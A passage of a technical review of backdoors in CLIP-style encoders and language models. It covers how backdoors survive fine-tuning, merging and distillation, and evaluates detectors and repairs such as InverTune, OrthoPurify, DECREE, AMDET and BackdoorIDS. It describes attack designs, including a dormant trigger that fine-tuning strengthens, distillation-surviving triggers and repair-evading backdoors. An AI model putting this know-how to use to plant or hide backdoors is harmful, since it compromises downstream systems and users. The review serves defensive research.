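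The fine-tuning data matter too. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CLIP models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The victim used 16 clean images per class. In one setting, the attacker built the backdoor with half of a dataset's classes and the victim fine-tuned on the other half. In the other, the attacker used ImageNet and the victim used a different dataset. Before fine-tuning, the attacks in the table below succeeded between 83% and almost 100% of the time. The table gives their success rates after fine-tuning.

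| Victim's dataset | Patch, same dataset | Patch, built on ImageNet | Blended picture, same dataset | Blended picture, built on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.52% | 4.49% | 83.42% | 28.72% |
| Flowers102 | 68.97% | 20.58% | 72.66% | 32.89% |
| Food101 | 98.62% | 40.15% | 99.12% | 44.80% |
| OxfordPets | 78.79% | 56.98% | 80.70% | 86.15% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 82.91% | 63.58% | 84.93% | 64.57% |

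In nine of the ten comparisons, the backdoor survived better when the attacker had used the same dataset as the victim. A provider who publishes a general-purpose encoder usually doesn't know the victim's data, but even without that knowledge, most of the attacks still succeeded often enough to worry someone building on the encoder.

Li and colleagues also built a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning makes stronger. On all five datasets, its trigger succeeded less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards. In terms of the calculation above, steps that reduce the loss on clean data also raise the target's margin. On Caltech101, the attack still succeeded 96.50% of the time when the victim trained all the weights and 94.14% when they trained only a prompt.

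The result calls for caution because the target was the first class of each dataset, which is hard to reconcile with an attacker who doesn't know the dataset. There is also no success rate for a clean model after the same fine-tuning, and the trigger is tuned noise that might fool such a model to some extent. Still, the change from under 1% to over 99% shows that fine-tuning is not a dependable defence, and that a harmless result before fine-tuning is little evidence that the model will be safe afterwards.

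### Merging models

Builders sometimes merge several fine-tuned versions of a model by combining their weights. If every version started from the weights θ₀, and version *i* changed them by Δᵢ, a simple merged model has the weights

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i \Delta_i$$

where λ sets how much of the changes to keep. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, studied merged CLIP image encoders in which one contributor had supplied a backdoored version. They define a backdoor vector as the difference between the weights of a backdoored version and those of a clean version fine-tuned for the same task. When they merged one backdoored version with nine clean ones at λ = 0.1, this vector entered the result at a tenth of its original size. Attack success rises steeply as the vector grows, so diluting it can weaken a backdoor considerably.

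Dilution helps less if the trigger exploits a weakness that the starting model already had, because all the versions share it. Pawlak and colleagues found that such triggers survive merging well. They also found that adding the vector of one attack could strengthen another. The effect was strong when the attacks differed only in the patch's position or the random seed used to make it, and weaker when they had different targets or tasks. Merging in two compromised models could therefore be worse than merging in one.

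The formula also suggests that merging won't dilute a backdoor inherited from the starting model. If θ₀ is compromised, the merged model still contains θ₀ at full strength, however many versions the builder combines. The backdoor would fade only if the fine-tuned changes happened to counteract it. This is an inference that the experiments didn't test, because they started with a clean θ₀.

Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence in which the defender plants a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, and subtracts its vector from the merged model. They report that this also suppresses unknown attacks, because the vectors of different backdoors point in partly similar directions.

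### Distilling a new model

Distillation trains a student model, usually smaller, to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, so it can learn a backdoor only from the teacher's outputs on the training data. If the trigger never appears in that data, the outputs may contain no sign of the backdoor.

The evidence comes from language models. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2, whose triggers made them comply with harmful requests, into student models using a standard set of clean instructions. The teachers complied with between 10.3% and 93.3% of triggered requests. The students complied with 0.7% to 5.7%, at most 3 percentage points more than they did without the trigger. The trigger words were rare or absent in the clean instructions.

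De Muri and colleagues then designed a backdoor triggered by words that are common in training data but seldom appear together. It succeeded in up to about 60% of cases in the students, and it often transferred even when the student was trained on data the attacker had not planned for. Students of a clean teacher produced harmful answers in about 10% of cases, or 20% after training on mathematics, so the backdoor accounts for most but not all of the 60%.

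Image encoders may behave similarly, though they have much richer outputs to copy. A student trained to match a teacher's embeddings of ordinary photographs would probably not learn the teacher's response to an unusual patch. It could learn the response to a trigger that occurs naturally in photographs, because it would then be trained on some of the teacher's false embeddings. De Muri and colleagues mention earlier work in which natural image patterns passed backdoors on to student image classifiers. If a developer starts the student from a copy of the teacher's weights, the student inherits the backdoor directly, though fine-tuning may weaken or remove it.

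### Repairing CLIP: from CleanCLIP to InverTune

CleanCLIP, which Bansal and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to improve on plain fine-tuning. It trains CLIP on clean image-caption pairs with the usual loss, plus a second loss that gives altered copies of the same image or text similar embeddings, much as SimCLR does for images. This is meant to make the encoders rely more on the content of each input and less on a false link between pictures and captions.

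Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, object that CleanCLIP doesn't identify which labels the backdoor affects, so it trains on more data than necessary. Their method, EftCLIP, compares the objects CLIP identifies in a picture with those a separate segmentation model finds. Mismatches point to the trigger and the affected labels, and the builder can then fine-tune on a smaller set of clean pairs chosen for those labels. EftCLIP detected the trigger in 87.4% to 90.1% of triggered pictures, but a builder who has only a downloaded checkpoint usually has no triggered pictures to examine.

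InverTune, the method by Sun and colleagues, doesn't need them. It first computes a single noise pattern that makes the suspect model misclassify as many pictures as possible. A backdoored model gives a disproportionate share of these pictures the target label. With Liang's BadCLIP and the target "mushroom", the share of pictures classified as "mushroom" rose by 97.23 percentage points, while the next largest rise, for a related fungus, was 2.13 points. With BadEncoder, the rise for "mushroom" was only 4.20 points, but still the largest. InverTune then constructs a patch that makes the model assign the label with the largest rise, and uses this patch in place of the unknown trigger.

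In the last step, it selects the neurons that react most strongly to the stand-in trigger and retrains only those. For a clean picture *x* with text *t*, and the same picture *x̃* with the stand-in trigger, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{i}\big(a_i(x) - a_i(\tilde{x})\big)^2 + \beta\,\big(s'(x,t) - s(x,t)\big)^2$$

where *aᵢ* is the activity of neuron *i*, *s* is the similarity before the repair and *s′* the similarity during it. The first term makes the neurons respond as if the trigger weren't there, and the second protects performance on clean pictures. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this training does penalise the response to a trigger.

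Sun and colleagues compared the methods on a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. The table gives attack success in zero-shot ImageNet classification.

| Backdoor | No repair | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 87.73% | 33.67% | 4.62% | 0.02% |
| Pattern blended in | 96.35% | 64.10% | 52.36% | 0.14% |
| Wave pattern | 82.57% | 55.59% | 36.72% | 0.28% |
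| Slight warping | 96.18% | 58.38% | 24.98% | 0.09% |
| BadEncoder | 80.13% | 19.71% | 5.21% | 1.02% |
| Liang's BadCLIP | 98.36% | 86.03% | 75.17% | 0.49% |

The paper's main result is an average reduction of 97.87% in attack success, with a 3.07% loss of clean accuracy. Both figures match the percentage-point drops for Liang's BadCLIP alone, where clean accuracy fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. Averaged over the six attacks, success fell by 89.88 points and clean accuracy by about 2.6 points.

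Clean accuracy fell more on two transformer encoders, which have a more modern design. Against the same attack, it dropped by 6.14 points on ViT-B/32 and 6.98 on ViT-B/16, while attack success fell to below 0.2% on both. A builder might reasonably hesitate to accept that loss for a model that is only under suspicion, though on a clean ResNet-50 model the procedure reduced accuracy by less than one point.

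InverTune depends heavily on identifying the right target label. When Sun and colleagues gave it a random wrong label, "bee", the attack still succeeded 78.88% of the time. The search covers the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it could miss a target unlike any of them, and InverTune presumably can't remove a backdoor that has no target. When one model contained four backdoors, three still had success rates above 20% after one round of repair, but a second round brought all four below 2.4%.

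InverTune tested its repaired models on zero-shot classification and on using COCO pictures to retrieve captions, where attack success was at most 1.73%. It tested CleanCLIP on the same two uses. Both depend on the image-text score, which is what InverTune corrects. The results don't show whether a classifier trained on the repaired embeddings, or a language model that receives the feature grid, would still respond to the trigger. A repaired encoder might also work poorly with an existing connector, since the repair changes the features the connector learned to use.

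### Removing the backdoor from the weights

Yang and colleagues' method, OrthoPurify, works on the difference between a suspect model's weights and the weights it started from. For a weight matrix that was originally *W₀* and is *W* in the suspect model, the update is Δ*W* = *W* − *W₀*. The method finds the ten main directions of this update, then fine-tunes the original weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples and finds the main directions of that update too.

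Most directions of a backdoored update lie within 30° of the clean ones. A few are more than 70° away, and Yang and colleagues call these hijacked, because training seems to have diverted them from the task to the backdoor. OrthoPurify collects all directions more than 50° away in a matrix *D* and removes their part of the update:

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

The procedure requires no training afterwards and takes less than a minute. In tests with the same six backdoors, attack success fell to 0% for every backdoor in both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, on captioning and question answering alike. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions from LLaVA-1.5 left average success rates of 37% to 71%, which is good evidence that the selected directions matter. Performance on ordinary pictures mostly held up, but the question-answering score of a LLaVA-1.5 model without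 any backdoor fell from 71.03 to 66.93.

Those backdoors were in the connector. A test with BadVision, which alters only the image encoder, is more relevant to a shared encoder. The target appeared in 96.88% of LLaVA-1.5's outputs on triggered pictures before the repair and 6.84% after it, compared with 2.73% for a clean model. Caption quality rose slightly. On a CLIP model, the repair cut a patch backdoor's success rate in ImageNet classification from 95.29% to 0%, with no loss of accuracy. OrthoPurify has thus passed tests in captioning, question answering and classification, but the captioning and classification tests used different compromised encoders, so these results don't show that one repair makes a single checkpoint safe for all three tasks.

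An attacker who knows the repair method can weaken it by keeping the backdoor's directions close to the clean ones. At the usual threshold of 50°, such an attack still succeeded more than 91% of the time after the repair. Lowering the threshold to 20° brought the success rate back to 0%, with little loss of caption quality.

The method also needs clean original weights. These exist if a third party has altered and republished a public encoder, but a builder who has them could often just use them instead. The repair is more useful when someone has fine-tuned the encoder for a task and the builder wants to keep the benefit of that training. If the backdoor came from poisoned data in the original training, it is already part of *W₀*, so subtracting the published weights would leave it in place.

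## Detecting a compromised checkpoint, and what is known of released ones

Repairing an encoder usually lowers its accuracy somewhat, so a builder wants to know first whether a checkpoint has a backdoor. Testing it on ordinary pictures won't show this, because a backdoor hardly changes accuracy on them. Some detectors inspect the model before anyone uses it, while others inspect each picture as the system runs.

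### Why detectors built for classifiers fit encoders poorly

Many detectors for ordinary image classifiers try to reconstruct the trigger. For each label, Neural Cleanse, a well-known example, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign that label to other images. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

An encoder has no list of labels for a detector to check. A builder could train a classifier on the encoder's embeddings and scan that instead, but Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) showed how this can fail in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. They planted a backdoor in a small encoder, using a picture of the digit one as the target. They then trained three classifiers on the encoder's output and scanned each with Neural Cleanse and ABS, a similar detector.

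| Classifier's task | Is the target among its labels? | Neural Cleanse (backdoor if above 2) | ABS (backdoor if above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Everyday objects (STL-10) | no | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs | no | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both detectors found the backdoor only in the classifier that had the target as a label, and Neural Cleanse barely detected it there. A builder would have to guess the attacker's target to know which classifier to train. The test covered only one encoder, though, and the negative results on the other two tasks are a little surprising. If the trigger sent every picture to the same wrong label, as seems likely when the target is missing, Neural Cleanse should have found a small pattern for that label. Feng and colleagues give no success rate for those tasks, so it is unclear whether the trigger had a more scattered effect or the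 search missed the pattern.

Zero-shot classification has no trained classifier to scan, but a builder can list class names and search for a pattern for each one, much as InverTune does, with the same risk of missing a target outside the list. Their claim that such detectors cannot be applied to this task therefore seems too strong.

Another approach is to train a detector on many clean and backdoored models. One such method, MNTD, needs 2,048 of each. Feng and colleagues estimate that creating one backdoored encoder by contrastive training takes 48 hours, so creating 2,048 of them one after another would take more than 11 years.

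### DECREE: a search for convergence

Feng and colleagues' detector, DECREE, needs neither labels nor a classifier. It relies on a targeted trigger making a backdoored encoder produce similar embeddings for unrelated images. Adding the trigger to 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images raised the average cosine similarity of their embeddings from 0.24 to 0.99 on a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 on a clean one.

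The defender doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE searches for a pattern with the same effect. It starts with a random pattern *t* and a mask *m*, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

It then adjusts both to solve

$$\min_{m,t}\ \|m\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x'_p),\,f(x'_q)\big) > \beta$$

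DECREE looks for the smallest pattern that gives a batch of N different pictures nearly the same embedding. Covering most of every picture with the same pattern would make the embeddings similar on any encoder, so only an unusually small pattern is suspicious. The last step therefore compares the pattern's size with a threshold. (The paper defines the mask the other way round, as the share of each pixel that is kept, but minimising that would favour large patterns.)

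Feng and colleagues evaluated the detector DECREE on 444 encoders, including large ones pre-trained on ImageNet and on CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs. They reported high accuracy, even with little or no access to the pre-training data. Their threat model is limited to image encoders and to fixed triggers that work on any picture. In later tests by Liu and Zhang, DECREE detected encoders backdoored with BadEncoder but missed those backdoored with BadVision.

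### AMDET: the same idea for text encoders

Finding a backdoor in the text encoder requires a different search, because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually like pixels. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with AMDET, which searches for a vector to insert among the token embeddings rather than for actual words.

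They start from how a trigger changes a text encoder's outputs. The encoder produces an output for every token, and in an ordinary prompt these outputs differ. A trigger makes them very similar, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. The encoder's attention, which determines how much each token influences the others, shifts to the trigger, and most of the meaning of the other words is lost.

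AMDET inserts the same adjustable vector *v* near the start of 4,000 ordinary prompts. Write *P* for a prompt, *P* ⊕ *v* for the prompt with the vector, *f* for the suspect encoder and *f₀* for an "anchor", an official or earlier version of the model that the defender assumes is clean. For each prompt, the search tries to minimise

$$-\sum_{i,j}\cos(h_i,h_j)\;+\;\lambda\cos\big(f(P\oplus v),f(P)\big)\;+\;\gamma\cos\big(f(P\oplus v),f_0(P\oplus v)\big)$$

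where *hᵢ* is the suspect encoder's output for token *i* of the altered prompt. The first term makes the outputs for all the tokens similar. The second moves the prompt's embedding away from its original position, and the third favours a vector that affects the suspect encoder differently from the anchor.

A clean encoder may also contain a vector of this kind, so AMDET makes one more check. It moves *v* slightly in different directions to measure how the loss curves around it. The loss tends to form a smooth bowl in backdoored models and a more irregular shape in clean ones. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because training optimised the backdoor directly. The argument isn't fully convincing, since the search minimises the same loss in both cases, but the check helps in practice. When they relaxed it, the share of flagged models that had a backdoor fell from 75.65% to 63.43%.

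For the main test, they made 1,800 backdoored models and fine-tuned 1,800 clean ones from three types of text encoder, including LongCLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts.

| Text encoder | Trigger tied to | Backdoored models found | Flagged models that were backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | a text | 91.67% | 87.30% |
| CLIP | an image | 90.67% | 87.74% |
| LongCLIP | a text | 98.00% | 88.29% |
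| LongCLIP | an image | 94.65% | 87.88% |
| SigLIP | a text | 79.67% | 100% |
| SigLIP | an image | 78.66% | 100% |

The overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.90%. If the clean models were spread evenly over the six rows, AMDET wrongly flagged about 40 of 300 clean models in the first row, or 13%. With SigLIP, it flagged no clean models but missed about a fifth of the backdoored ones. In separate CLIP experiments, apparently with the same settings, only 75.65% of flagged models had a backdoor.

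An AMDET scan takes five to six minutes on one high-end consumer graphics card, which is fast enough for a builder to run before using a checkpoint. AMDET also recovers an approximation of the target. When Wang and colleagues passed the recovered vector to an image generator, it produced images of much the same thing as it did with the real trigger, so a builder could see the attacker's target. AMDET found at least 96% of the backdoors planted by an attacker who knew how the method worked.

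Wang and colleagues say AMDET needs no prior knowledge of the training data, the trigger or the target, but it does need an anchor. Without the term that compares the suspect encoder with the anchor, it detected none of the backdoored models. AMDET therefore shares OrthoPurify's weakness. If the backdoor came from poisoned data in the original training, the anchor would have it too, and the scan would probably miss it.

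AMDET examines only the text encoder, so it is relevant to search, ranking and image generation but can't find BadEncoder or any other backdoor confined to the image encoder. Anyone who uses both encoders would need to scan both.

### Masking a picture step by step

Run-time detectors look for signs that a particular picture is activating a backdoor, and don't have to decide whether the checkpoint is compromised. BackdoorIDS, by Huang and colleagues, needs only the suspect encoder and the picture, with no clean data or trusted model for comparison.

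It works in four steps:

1. Divide the picture into 256 patches and cover them one at a time in random order, stopping when three quarters are covered.
2. Compute an embedding after each patch.
3. Measure the average distance between the first five embeddings, and multiply it by a fixed factor to get a radius.
4. Group embeddings that lie within this radius of one another. If there is more than one group, flag the picture.

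As an ordinary picture is gradually covered, its embedding drifts, and the sequence usually forms a single group. When a picture contains the trigger, the encoder responds almost entirely to it, so covering other parts changes the embedding very little at first, which makes the radius small. Once enough of the trigger is covered, it stops working, and the embedding jumps to a position that reflects the remaining real content. This jump is larger than the radius, so the embeddings form separate groups.

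Huang and colleagues tested this on classification and on captioning with LLaVA-1.5. Drupe, the attack in the second row, is designed to make triggered embeddings harder to tell apart from clean ones.

| Attack | Encoder and test | Triggered pictures caught | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | small encoder, house numbers | 95.78% | 17.38% |
| Drupe | small encoder, traffic signs | 82.75% | 19.18% |
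| Liang's BadCLIP | CLIP with ResNet-50, ImageNet | 93.08% | 28.38% |
| Liang's BadCLIP | CLIP with ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 95.84% | 25.76% |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5, COCO captions | 97.00% | 23.78% |

The BadVision result stands out because two earlier run-time detectors caught only 41% and 7% of the triggered pictures in the same test. BackdoorIDS's misses may also be less serious than they look, because only 49% of the triggered pictures it missed in the Drupe test produced the target label, compared with 90% of those it caught.

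False alarms are a much bigger problem. In the Drupe test, BackdoorIDS flagged 2,661 pictures, but only 523 had the trigger, even though the researchers had put triggers on 5% of the test set. In a real system, triggers would presumably be far rarer, so nearly every flagged picture would be harmless. If the system rejects flagged pictures and each rejection counts as an error, the ViT-B/32 model's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures falls from 61.39% to 46.92%. Huang and colleagues consider this loss acceptable for the added security. That might be true for a system that can send doubtful pictures to a person, but hardly for one that has to answer every time. The researchers also report that other settings bring false alarms close to zero while still catching more triggered pictures than earlier methods do.

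For LLaVA-1.5, the check takes about 3.2 seconds per picture, compared with 9.9 seconds for the model's own answer.

### Comparing the encoder with others

The Platonic Defense, by Chen and colleagues, compares a suspect encoder with trusted ones. Large encoders trained independently tend to represent the same pictures as similar to each other, even when their designs and training methods differ. If the suspect encoder represents a photo of a dog as a truck while two trusted encoders represent it as a dog, the mismatch is a sign of tampering.

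Different encoders produce embeddings that can't be compared directly, so the defender trains a small network to map them all into a common space. In training, the network receives embeddings of the same clean picture as matching examples and embeddings of different pictures as mismatches. For a new picture, it computes

$$-E = \alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h,\,h_k) + \beta$$

where *h* is the mapped embedding from the suspect encoder, *h₁* to *h_K* are those from K trusted encoders, and α and β are numbers learned in training. A high value of *E* means that the encoders disagree. A second version of the network goes further and estimates what the suspect embedding should have been, given the trusted ones, so that the system can still answer.

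Chen and colleagues used SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 as the trusted encoders. For seven attacks on an encoder trained on images alone, correcting the embeddings lowered average attack success in a trained classifier from 99.18% to 3.43% and raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 0.60% to 66.49%. For two attacks on CLIP, average success in zero-shot classification was 0.00% after the correction. These figures do not measure the share of triggered pictures that the method detects. The tests covered only classification, so it is unknown whether the method helps a language model that uses the whole feature grid.

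Clean accuracy rose slightly in the tests on the image-only encoder. Removing a backdoor shouldn't improve accuracy on images without a trigger, so the corrected embedding probably includes useful information from the trusted encoders. A builder who has a trusted encoder could often use it instead of the suspect one, as with OrthoPurify's clean weights, unless other parts of the system already depend on the suspect encoder's embeddings.

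It also depends on the trusted encoders being clean. In a test with four of them, compromising SigLIP 2 alone raised attack success to 25.7%, while compromising any one of the other three left it at zero. The attack always succeeded when all four were compromised. Encoders from different developers could acquire the same backdoor if their training data included the same poisoned web pages.

### Finding and repainting the trigger

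CLIPGuard, the region-level defence by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, tries to remove the trigger from the picture. It covers one cell of a grid at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. A separate model then outlines the objects or shapes in the most sensitive cells, and CLIPGuard paints over each outlined region *r* with plausible background to produce a new picture *x̂ᵣ*. It gives the region a score:

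$$\text{Score}(r) = \alpha\,\big\|f(\hat{x}_r)-f(x)\big\| + \beta\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t\in T}\big(\cos(x,t)-\cos(\hat{x}_r,t)\big)$$

Here *T* contains the *k* texts that best fit the original picture, and cos(*x*, *t*) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of picture *x* and text *t*. A region scores highly if painting over it changes the picture's embedding a lot and makes the picture fit those texts less well. When the score exceeds a threshold, the system uses the repainted version.

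On STL-10, CLIPGuard reduced the average success rate of four older kinds of attack from 98.41% to 3.22%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 90.04% to 83.95%. One likely reason is that the main object in an ordinary picture can also score highly, since painting over a dog makes the picture fit "dog" less well. With CLIPGuard in use, Liang's BadCLIP succeeded 3.34% of the time, and attacks using printed words succeeded 4.98% of the time. With the grid size that worked best, the procedure took 0.16 seconds per STL-10 picture.

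Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't report how often CLIPGuard finds the trigger or how often it repaints a clean picture, so its results can't be compared directly with those of BackdoorIDS. They say they tested both zero-shot and trained classifiers but give a single figure for each attack. For an attack that blends a pattern over the whole picture, the success rate fell from 97.34% to 6.19%, and it is hard to see why repainting one region works so well against it.

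Their results labelled "ImageNet" call for more caution because it is unclear which test they describe. The dataset was Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily recognised classes, yet clean accuracy without any defence was only about 58%. A ten-class test should be far easier than one with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the BadCLIP figures of 58.60% clean accuracy and 98.80% attack success almost exactly match those Liang and colleagues reported for the full set.

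### An accidental backdoor in a released model

The clearest evidence about a released model concerns an unintentional backdoor. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports that this backdoor was already present in Conceptual Captions, the dataset in which Carlini and Terzis planted their triggers, and that a popular model released by OpenCLIP had learned it from the data.

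Accidental backdoors are plausible because CLIP learns from images and captions in the same way whether an attacker or a stock-photo site supplied them. An attacker who noticed such a backdoor could use it without poisoning any data.

The researchers could trace this backdoor to its source because the dataset is public. Wang and colleagues point out that the data behind pre-trained and fine-tuned models are usually private, so outsiders can't trace backdoors this way for most checkpoints.

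### Backdoor-like behaviour in OpenAI's CLIP

Wang and colleagues also ran their search on OpenAI's official CLIP and found what they call a "natural backdoor feature". When the recovered vector was in the prompt, an image generator produced very similar pictures regardless of the prompt's other words.

This is much weaker evidence of a backdoor than the OpenCLIP case. The vector came from an optimisation that can choose any values. There may be no word or phrase that produces it, so someone who can only type prompts might be unable to use it. Wang and colleagues compare it to a universal adversarial perturbation, a single alteration that fools an untampered model on many inputs. They treat the official model as clean, and nothing in their results suggests tampering.

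A detection method that only tests whether some input can override everything else would flag a clean CLIP model, so a positive scan doesn't prove that the model was attacked.

### Deliberate backdoors in circulation

BadEncoder showed that an attacker can alter and republish a finished encoder. It is harder to establish whether an attacker can poison data on the scale that large encoders need. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is feasible. Huang and colleagues cite that paper when they name poisoned web data as one route to a compromised encoder.

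Some statements understate how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. Wang and colleagues, citing Carlini and Terzis, write that poisoning less than 0.0001% of the training data can be enough for a successful attack. But that figure comes from Carlini and Terzis's attack without a trigger, which made a model mislabel one particular picture. Their backdoor, which had to work on any picture, needed far more. Still, the accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions shows that training on ordinary web data can create one, which makes a deliberate attempt more credible.

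Reports of malicious uploads to model hubs, where developers share checkpoints, are evidence of this threat only if the attacker altered the weights, not if the file merely carried harmful code.

The detection studies give no estimate of how many shared checkpoints are compromised. Wang and colleagues trained all 3,600 models in their main test themselves, and the tests of BackdoorIDS, the Platonic Defense and CLIPGuard used known attacks. Scanning a hub with current tools would also produce results that are hard to interpret. If a share *p* of checkpoints is backdoored, and a detector flags a share *r* of those and a share *q* of clean ones, the probability that a flagged checkpoint really has a backdoor is

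$$P(\text{backdoored} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + q\,(1-p)}$$

For AMDET on CLIP, *r* is about 0.92 and *q* about 0.13. If half the tested models are backdoored, 87% of the flags are correct. If only one checkpoint in 1,000 on a hub were backdoored, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct, and someone would have to investigate well over a hundred clean models for each real backdoor found. The false-alarm rate on a hub's varied models could also differ from the rate on models that one research group fine-tuned in the same way.

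A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that deliberate backdoors are rare. A well-made backdoor has almost no effect until someone uses the trigger, and even then the result may look like an ordinary mistake by the model. Users who notice it have little reason to suspect the encoder, particularly if they downloaded a complete system and don't know which encoder it contains. An attacker could also leave a backdoor unused for years. But a lack of confirmed cases wouldn't be evidence that compromised encoders are common, either.
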